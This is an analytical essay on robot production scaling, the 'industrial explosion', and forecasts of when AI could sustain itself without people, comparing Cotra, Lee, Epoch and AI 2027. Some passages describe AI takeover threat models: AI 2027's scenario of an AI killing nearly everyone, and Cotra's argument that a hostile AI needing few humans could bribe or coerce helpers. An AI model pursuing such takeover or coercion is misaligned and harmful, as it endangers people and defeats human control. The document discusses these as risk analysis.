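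The growth has continued so far. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, or about two doublings in 12 months. Companies shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

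Nobody knows the exact numbers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that one research firm counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The disagreement matters less for forecasts than it might seem, because a twofold difference shifts them by only one doubling.

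### What could a surge in demand do?

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, companies would want far more of them than factories could make. Denain and Rivière look for precedents in wars, when governments needed large numbers of complicated machines quickly. The table shows how much output multiplied each year before and after demand rose. The last column gives the ratio of the two rates.

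| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

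Denain and Rivière exclude the two extreme cases and use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times. This would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for established types such as arms and drones. For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime growth would then raise output to 10 to 30 million a year.

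The comparison could be wrong in either direction. A machine that could replace most manual workers might be worth more to its buyers than tanks were to governments. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and a robot company can't order them to make robots.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière also examine the physical limits on production. Tesla began trial production in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground on its factory there, and they think robot factories in China could take six to nine months to build. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

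The American company Agility now makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year in a plant of 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière assume that such a plant could eventually make about 6,000 a year, or 60% of Agility's target. That is at least 12 times its current output but close to what car factories achieve in the same space. At that output per square foot, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factories, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

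Most parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes in a year. The tightest limit is precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so the world could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else bought any of the gearboxes. A second kind of gearbox gives the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot.

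If output doubled every six months, it would grow from 16,000 robots to 500,000 in about two and a half years. More dexterous robots would reach the limit sooner. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if such designs tripled the number of gearboxes per robot, the limit would fall to about 170,000.

Gearbox makers can expand, however. Gearboxes need accuracy to within micrometres, whereas chips need nanometre accuracy and clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

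If the surge came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. IDC's ordinary market forecast for 2030 is just over 510,000, and the research firm Omdia expects annual shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

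### From 16,000 to ten million a year

Output has to grow 625-fold to get from 16,000 to ten million, which takes about 9.3 doublings. It takes about 7.3 doublings starting from the third quarter of 2026, when companies were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year.

| Doubling time | From 16,000 a year | From 64,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 9 months | 7.0 years | 5.5 years |
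| 16 months | 12.4 years | 9.7 years |

A modest change in the doubling time thus moves the date by years. Epoch's plausible range is also demanding, because going from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling every six to eight months, even though the new factories would produce little in the first year.

The number of robots in use depends on how long they last as well as how many are made each year. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years of round-the-clock work. At that lifespan, factories making 10 million robots a year could sustain only 30 million. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI would need 100 million or more. Sustaining 100 million would take about 33 million new robots a year at Todd's assumed lifespan, or 10 million a year if each robot lasted a decade.

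### The industrial explosion

Robots could also make robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production might speed up once AI can do most mental work. They expect three overlapping stages.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage of AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems monitor workers through cameras and microphones, tell them how to work better and reorganise their factories. They estimate that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the manual workforce could double as office workers lose their jobs and move into manual work. Together these changes would raise output about tenfold without better robots. The estimate probably counts some gains twice, because well-run firms also tend to have better workers.

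In the stage of fully autonomous robot factories, machines replace human workers, so growth no longer depends on the number of workers. Many factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole set reproduces even though no single robot copies itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a rough guide to the possible speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that animals eat food that other organisms have made, whereas industry has to extract its materials from rock, which takes perhaps 100 times as much energy per kilogram. Davidson and Hadshar's counterexample is duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in days using light, water and air, though duckweed doesn't have to make steel or chips.

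### Two ways to estimate the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double at the start of the robot-factory stage, with today's physical technology but unlimited AI to direct it. One method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. If K is the value of the factories and V is the value they add in a year, they could in principle make their own replacement in

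T = K / V years.

For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give V as $2.6 billion and K as $5.4 billion, so T is about 2.1 years. They must mean trillions, since $2.6 billion would be only $200 for each of the sector's around 13 million workers. The error cancels out in the ratio, so it doesn't affect T. They also give the formula for T upside down in a summary table, but use it correctly in the calculation.

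They then adjust the two-year doubling time. Building factories quickly costs more, and robots would have to replace human labour, which the figures don't include, but automated factories could run all night. They think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the average speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

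That is too optimistic, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, because today's price covers only a small share of the factory's cost. Companies might spread that cost over ten years, but if the robots are to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in one year too. Suppose, for illustration, that the factory accounts for $20,000 of the $100,000. With a doubling time of T years, its share rises to $20,000 × 10/T, and the robot breaks even when

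240,000 × T = 80,000 + 200,000/T.

This gives a T of about 1.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years, then halve that because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the other one.

The main conclusion of *The Industrial Explosion* is a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The paper describes the appendix as rough, and the calculations can't distinguish well between the two estimates.

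### What the estimates assume

Both calculations start with robots that can do any physical job as well as a person. Whether AI research will soon produce such robots is a separate question. Drexler's *Toward deep automation* argues that even without them, factories could need far less labour if AI got much better at designing specialised machines. In that case, the number of humanoids would be a poor measure of progress.

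A few jobs that machines can't do, which the economists Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", could hold back everything else. If people still had to do a tenth of the work of making each robot, the same workforce could support only ten times the original output, which is just over three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar assume full automation, so their doubling time applies only once machines are close to full closure in labour and know-how.

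They also assume that factories put everything they produce into further growth. In reply to a critic, they acknowledge that people now reinvest only about 20% of output and that robots would double five times more slowly at that rate. Wear makes the effect larger. If s is the share of output reinvested and d is the share of machinery that wears out each year, the growth rate is

g = s × V/K − d,

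and the doubling time is about 0.69/g. The table uses the US manufacturing figures with invented rates of wear. The last column triples productivity, the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

| Share reinvested | Machinery worn out each year | Doubling time at 2022 productivity | With productivity tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 100% | 10% | 1.8 years | 0.5 years |
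| 100% | One third | 4.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 20% | None | 7.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | No growth | 3.7 years |
| 20% | One third | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The doubling time in the top row is shorter than Davidson and Hadshar's two years because new machines immediately start making more machines. Doubling in a year or less requires both high reinvestment and much higher productivity. An AI population without people might reinvest nearly all its output, since none would go to human consumption. While people are still buying cars and houses, robots could multiply that fast only if investors diverted resources from the rest of the economy.

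Raw materials may be a tighter limit. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited average times for opening a mine: over a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, almost two years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson and Hadshar reply that a three-year construction time doesn't limit robots to one doubling every three years, since builders could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the last. This is correct, but somebody would have to commit to those mines three years before there were enough robots to need them. The reply also doesn't address the time needed for exploration.

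A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another panel, which limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. Another reader pointed this out and put the minimum at a year, but it is slightly shorter because new panels can start contributing energy immediately. If each panel took one year to generate that energy, the number of panels could double in about eight months, provided all their energy went into making more panels. Factories and batteries need energy too, which lengthens the time. Existing power stations could help at first, but they would soon be too small.

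### Does money measure what robots need?

Both of Davidson and Hadshar's methods use money as a proxy for physical things. A robot's $100,000 in earnings pays for another robot only if the parts are still available at the old price. If the earnings of millions of robots were spent on gearboxes at once, gearboxes would become expensive. Wages for manual work would also fall as robots took it over, so each robot would earn less than $240,000 a year.

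Estimates based on weight can mislead in the same way. Todd notes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, which together weigh 135 billion kilograms. If converted car factories could turn out half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make almost a billion a year, and he thinks this might take less than five years. But with six planetary gearboxes each, those robots would need about 5 billion gearboxes a year, roughly 1,700 times current world production. One of Todd's readers expected the move from handmade precision robots to mass production to take 20 years, because each joint needs fine tolerances and each finished robot needs calibrating.

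*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, addresses part of this problem by using US government tables that list what every industry buys from every other industry, so that a robot's demand for steel also counts as demand for ore, furnaces and electricity. It estimates that the economy could double in about a year with full automation, current production methods and output concentrated in the industries that matter most for growth. A later part of the series shortens this to four to eight months by assuming cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates about a year, but it uses the same kind of tables, so it adds little independent confirmation.

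These tables still measure flows in dollars and put many products into each category, so a shortage of one type of gearbox or one chemical wouldn't show up. Gold and silver may be another gap. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of these metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, although manufacturers would use less as prices rose.

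### Learning curves

Later doublings could be faster because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper each time production doubled, according to Todd, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. If robots also became 20% cheaper with each doubling, ten doublings would reduce the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,700 (100,000 × 0.8¹⁰).

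Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots take half as much effort to make, their numbers can double in half the time. In most of the industries they looked at, costs halved after one to ten doublings of production. For the whole US economy, it took about three. They found no trustworthy data for robots and guess one to five doublings. The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling of robot numbers took a year and each later one were shorter than the one before by a constant percentage.

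| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 12 months |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |

Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by about a thousand, so learning could save years. But nobody can build a factory in 17 hours, so the formula must fail at some point. Taken literally, even the row for three doublings implies infinitely many robots in less than five years.

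Lower cost doesn't always mean faster construction, either. A company might halve the price of a robot by using cheaper materials without building its factories any faster. Davidson and Hadshar add that if mines, power stations or other necessary equipment improved more slowly than robots, that equipment would limit how fast robots could multiply.

Learning might also be faster than in the past if AI did the engineering. One critic argued that a superintelligence would need fewer attempts to improve a product, so costs would fall more steeply. Davidson and Hadshar instead expect a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, it would reach a given cost with a tenth as many robots, but costs would then continue along the same curve. The critic replied that a superintelligence might be able to keep improving a design after people would have stopped, and Davidson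 and Hadshar accepted that this could happen.

### Why the two studies give different answers

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly people could expand production of particular robots in the first few years of a boom. They assume human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast machines could multiply after people had stopped doing the work. Because these are different questions, the gearbox shortage doesn't refute the industrial explosion, nor does the current six-month doubling time for humanoids support it.

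Humanoids can double every six months now because they use a tiny share of the economy's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that outside investment could let robots multiply faster than they pay for themselves until the market is saturated. Ten million robots a year at $100,000 each would cost $1 trillion, which the world could afford. After five more doublings at the same price, they would cost $32 trillion a year, more than a quarter of world output. Cheaper robots would postpone the problem, but eventually robots could multiply only as fast as the mines, factories and power stations that supply them.

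Growth might therefore be fast at first, slow as robot production outgrew the industries that supply it, and speed up again if robots expanded those industries. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Robots would probably help most outside the assembly plants. Assembling ten million humanoids a year would take at most 120,000 workers, so about 1% of one year's robots could replace them all. The other 99% would be more useful building gearbox factories, mines and power stations.

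## When could AI do without people, and why do forecasters disagree?

To do without people, AI systems would need capable robots, quick repairs, nearly full closure and enough factories, all at once. Few people have estimated when this could happen, and the estimates of two who have debated it, Cotra and Lee, are decades apart.

### The direct forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks AI systems could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. His median is 50 years.

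Cotra puts the chance that AI could do without people within ten years above 50%, while Lee puts it below 10% even within twenty. Someone who starts from Lee's estimate would need evidence at least nine times as likely if Cotra is right as if Lee is to reach 50%. Two independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if Cotra is right, would together meet that minimum.

Neither forecast comes from a model. Lee calls his a strong intuition, based on his reporting about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra bases hers on the expectation that companies will automate physical and mental work in parallel and that AI will become much more intelligent in general, as she and Lee discussed in their debate. Part of the probability in her forecast comes from the possibility of microscopic machines, which might make humanoid robots unnecessary.

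Most other forecasts that give dates cover only mental work. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Cotra said she expected AI to surpass the best humans at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. Together with her January forecast, this suggests that she expects physical work to follow within a few years. Redwood Research puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

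### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025, gives the most detailed dated story. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and by mid-2028 a superintelligent system is planning new factories in special economic zones in the United States. China builds similar zones. There are few robots at first, so the AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

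In the *AI 2027* scenario, special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A year later the zones are overcrowded, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone and continues with only its robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* likewise suggests that AI could survive without people as early as 2030.

An appendix to AI 2027 compares the build-up of a robot economy with the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War, but assumes that superintelligent managers would make the build-up about five times faster. Early growth is easier because the robot economy can buy from human mines and factories. Once it is as large as the human economy, it has to obtain its own ore and energy.

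The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year. Companies were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, so reaching 12 million a year by the end of 2028 would take 7.6 doublings in 28 months, or one every 3.7 months. American fighter production doubled about every eight months during the war. The comparison with humanoid shipments is loose because the scenario includes robots of other shapes, but its schedule is much faster than Epoch AI's estimate that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030.

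The scenario describes roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely course of events, while their medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. A mode can be much earlier than a median because a project has many more ways to run late than to finish early.

The authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. One milestone they track is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this had slipped to late 2029, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028.

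In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It also introduced a simple forecasting method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is the uplift now, U is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, u, which is hard to measure. An internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit of 1.04 would lengthen it to 44 months.

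These revisions provide little information about robots. The authors' main model leaves out the automation of chip design and hardware production, although two of the authors use their own judgement to adjust for this. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. If the whole scenario ran at 70–90% of its original speed, the date in mid-2030 would move to between early 2031 and late 2032. But the authors measured that speed mainly on software, computing and business, and a factory programme could be delayed much longer.

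| Milestone | Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra | January 2026 | Might happen within 5 years; more likely than not within 10 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Lee | 2026 | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% never |
| AI that can survive without people | AI 2027 | April 2025 | 2030, as part of a most likely path |
| AI better than top experts at all remote computer tasks | Cotra | October 2025 | Early 2030s |
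| Full automation of AI research | Redwood Research | 2026 | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |

### Cotra's six milestones

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides the path into six milestones by applying her scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, which here covers the whole production chain.

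| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: machines alone produce something | Within a couple of years, or possibly already | After AI masters research, once enough robots are in place |
| Parity: losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people | Perhaps another two years | Later, as more robots and AI come into use |
| Supremacy: output would rise if the people left | Within one more year | Last |

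Her intervals for research, added together, put supremacy at around 2031. In January she forecast that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not by early 2036. If the two posts are consistent, that leaves about five years for production to catch up with research.

Adequacy in research will be hard to observe, because no company will replace all its researchers with AI agents that are barely good enough. Cotra thinks that if agents had to replace every human researcher today, they would probably get stuck within weeks, but she isn't sure. Her definition of "full automation" of AI research, under which firing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, is somewhat more demanding than parity.

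Self-sufficiency requires a little more than adequacy in production, because machines that produce something may still wear out faster than they can replace themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip factories each year make half as many AI chips as are already in use, and that a sixth of the chips in use wear out. If everyone died, output could fall by up to two-thirds without the stock of chips shrinking, so the machines could be self-sufficient even if people had been doing much of the work. If normal output were only a fifth of the stock, it could fall by no more than a sixth.

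Self-sufficient AI might therefore arrive before parity in production, and well before supremacy. Cotra expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy, people will be worse than useless in pursuing any physical goal with a measurable result, from mining ore to fighting a war.

The step between the two columns is the most uncertain. Cotra thinks that once AI has mastered AI research, production will mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee expects that work to be the slow part.

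### Would automated AI research soon solve robotics?

Cotra expects AI systems improved by automated research to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. This would help robots more than chatbots, because varied robot data is scarce. If making a robot skill more general takes a thousand times more data, a thousandfold improvement in data efficiency would cancel the increase.

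Cotra thinks that at parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and some could work on robot control, robot hands and factory design. She told Wiblin that uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might follow AI that automates AI research within a year or less.

She also expects companies to use the results quickly, because the chip shortage gives them a strong incentive. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company could enter the supplier's business. And if the necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already be in use throughout the supply chain and can then be upgraded.

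Cotra's wider argument draws on the history of economic growth. Economists who expect slow change point out that growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% a year for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. People who expect fast change reply that growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1% a year, and that it accelerated as larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn supported still larger populations. If AIs and robots did everything needed to make more AIs and robots, they could restart that feedback. But this argument concerns how fast an economy could grow once machines could do all the work, and it gives little help in predicting when that will be.

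Part of the case against is that learning in the real world takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but often has to do so while performing real tasks inside organisations. Companies have to wait for the data to accumulate, and customers may not want to be test subjects. Customers have more reason to object when the machine could injure them.

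Construction takes time too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, while factory building and regulation slow automation. They expect each small gain in AI's intelligence to automate a little more of the economy, which then supplies the extra chips for the next small gain, so the whole process takes decades. *AI 2027* responds to the computing shortage by arguing that better researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's growth since 2020 came from better algorithms. That is a reasonable answer about computing power, but it doesn't address the time needed to build factories.

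Lee adds two problems, rare failures and the last few per cent of each job. Rare failures made it hard to predict when Waymo would succeed. For most tasks, he says, a simple robot bolted to the floor can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as a person brings it a box of parts. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and expand.

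This weakens Cotra's argument about incentives. A company earns money by making more chips, but if wages are only 1% of its costs, replacing all its remaining workers saves just 1%. The incentive would return if the industry grew so large that it ran out of workers, which is fairly likely if Cotra is right about demand. Until then, companies could stop just short of self-sufficiency because the last step wouldn't be worth the money.

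A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a fully capable humanoid prototype and mass use. Suppose this transition would take 15 years at today's pace, and that AI speeds up only the share of it that is software research, using invented values for that share.

| Share of the 15 years that is software research | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
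|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 20% | 13.5 years | 12.3 years |

If software is most of the problem, as Cotra suspects, automated research could bring the date forward by a decade. If it is a fifth of the problem, even infinitely fast research would save only three years. The table understates Cotra's case because it leaves out how AI could also shorten the physical part, by designing robots that are easier to build or by managing construction better. It also understates Lee's case, because it starts from a working prototype.

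### The evidence from AI research in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company, including about 15 interviews and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

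According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate from test scores is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the central estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

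Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR saw that evidence and had no obvious motive to exaggerate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found nothing likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

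But METR measured researchers working with AI, and Cotra's milestones are about what AI can do without them. AI could double researchers' output and still be unable to do research on its own. The doubling is therefore stronger evidence for her claim that progress will accelerate than for her claim that AI research is close to adequacy.

Tests in which AI does more of the research by itself give mixed results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate coding agent carried out the work. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score on each problem with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Some problems had only two human experts for comparison.

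That efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before then, so models now reach a given result with far fewer experiments. But their final scores aren't improving any faster and still double every 14.6 months. The test also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find one worth solving.

Models seem weaker at choosing what to research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions but did much worse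 on specific approaches. The comparison partly measures how conventional an idea is, since a brilliant proposal that nobody else pursued would score badly.

None of this research involved a robot. The best sign that mental progress carries over to robots is that general language models improved very quickly on the robot tests in the autumn of 2026. That supports Cotra on control, which is a software problem, but the tests didn't measure progress on gearboxes or mines.

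The research results may not carry over fully even to robot software. A model that chooses experiments well can find a good design in fewer attempts, but it can't reduce the number of trials needed to show that the design is dependable. Simulation would help only where it matches the real world closely enough to trust. So the 2026 evidence is a good reason to expect capable prototypes sooner, but a weaker reason to expect dependable robots in every mine and power station soon afterwards.

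### How many people would an AI population need?

Full self-sufficiency is an extreme milestone, and Cotra thinks policymakers may find a weaker one more useful, based on how many people an AI population needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

If N people sustain AI now, machines take over a share a of their work, and the industry grows to G times its present size, the number needed becomes

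N × G × (1 − a).

The table assumes that N is 30 million.

| Share of the work that machines take over | Industry at today's size | Industry ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 300 million |
| 90% | 3 million | 30 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Lee's expected path, with 95–99% automation and rapid expansion, could therefore leave millions of people at work. Reducing that number to thousands would take 99.99% automation at today's size.

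In the debate, Cotra asked Lee about a society in which AI supplies all the expertise and people do only the physical work. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the work, with only thousands of people handling the remaining tasks, much as a few workers load and unload machines in highly automated factories. Lee thinks the total would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, though he isn't sure which. A robot might do 99% of a job such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawling under buildings to connect them, but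 he argues that a person would have to be there for the rest.

Lee's point about location implies a minimum number of workers that the formula leaves out. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes about five employees, even if that person is rarely busy. If the chain had 20,000 such sites (an invented figure), it would need about 100,000 people, however little work remained. The AI could lower this minimum by closing small mines, designing equipment that can wait a week for repair, or flying a few crews between sites.

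AI instruction through earpieces would change who could do skilled work more than it would reduce the number of workers needed. An AI that knew how to service a lithography machine could guide any careful adult through the job, so the death of every chip engineer would no longer stop production. But a person would still have to do the physical work. Even if this guidance doubled what each worker could do, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, it would only halve the number of workers needed.

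Cotra cares about the number because it affects the risk of an AI takeover. A hostile AI that needed 30 million people would need a large part of society to cooperate. Once it needed only hundreds or thousands, it might find enough people who were willing to help or could be bribed or coerced. On this view, the danger of a takeover could arise well before AI could survive without people.

### What would change their minds?

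Collier asked both what they would expect to see within two or three years if the ten-year forecast were on track. Their answers overlap a good deal.

| Sign | What it would mean | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot skills stop improving | Cotra would move her date for the robot route later | The opposite has happened, with large gains since September |
| Robot hands improve steadily | Cotra's robot route looks more likely | No agreed measure of hands over time |
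| Machines take over more tasks across the AI production chain | Cotra is on track; if they don't, she expects slower progress | Nobody has mapped the whole chain |
| The number of humanoids takes off, even if they are mediocre | Lee would move his date earlier | Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, from a small base |
| Humanoids become cheaper and easier to repair | Lee would move his date earlier | Some are cheap, but companies publish little about repairs |

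The current growth in humanoid robot numbers may not yet be the sign Lee described, because little of the demand is for useful work. Denain and Rivière call the growth "probably anomalous" for this reason. They still give it some weight, because humanoid numbers are growing faster than those of many products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. A better test of Lee's doubts would be to count the robots that companies buy for paid work and replace when they wear out.

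Lee and Cotra disagree about the importance of non-humanoid robots. Lee treats humanoids as the "canary in the coal mine" because he thinks only a machine that can step into any job could replace the last worker. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people remain essential. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress too, as long as they keep taking over tasks in the chain. If fixed arms, driverless trucks and automated mines became common while humanoids stayed rare, both could therefore grow more confident in their own views.

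Counting the people who are still needed would avoid this problem, because the count doesn't depend on what shape of robot replaced the others. If the number fell from tens of millions to one million while AI production grew, Lee's last 1% would be shrinking. If it stayed level for years while more robots were built, Cotra's date would be hard to defend. Neither result would be much evidence about her microscopic route, which could succeed in a laboratory before any mine worker had been replaced.
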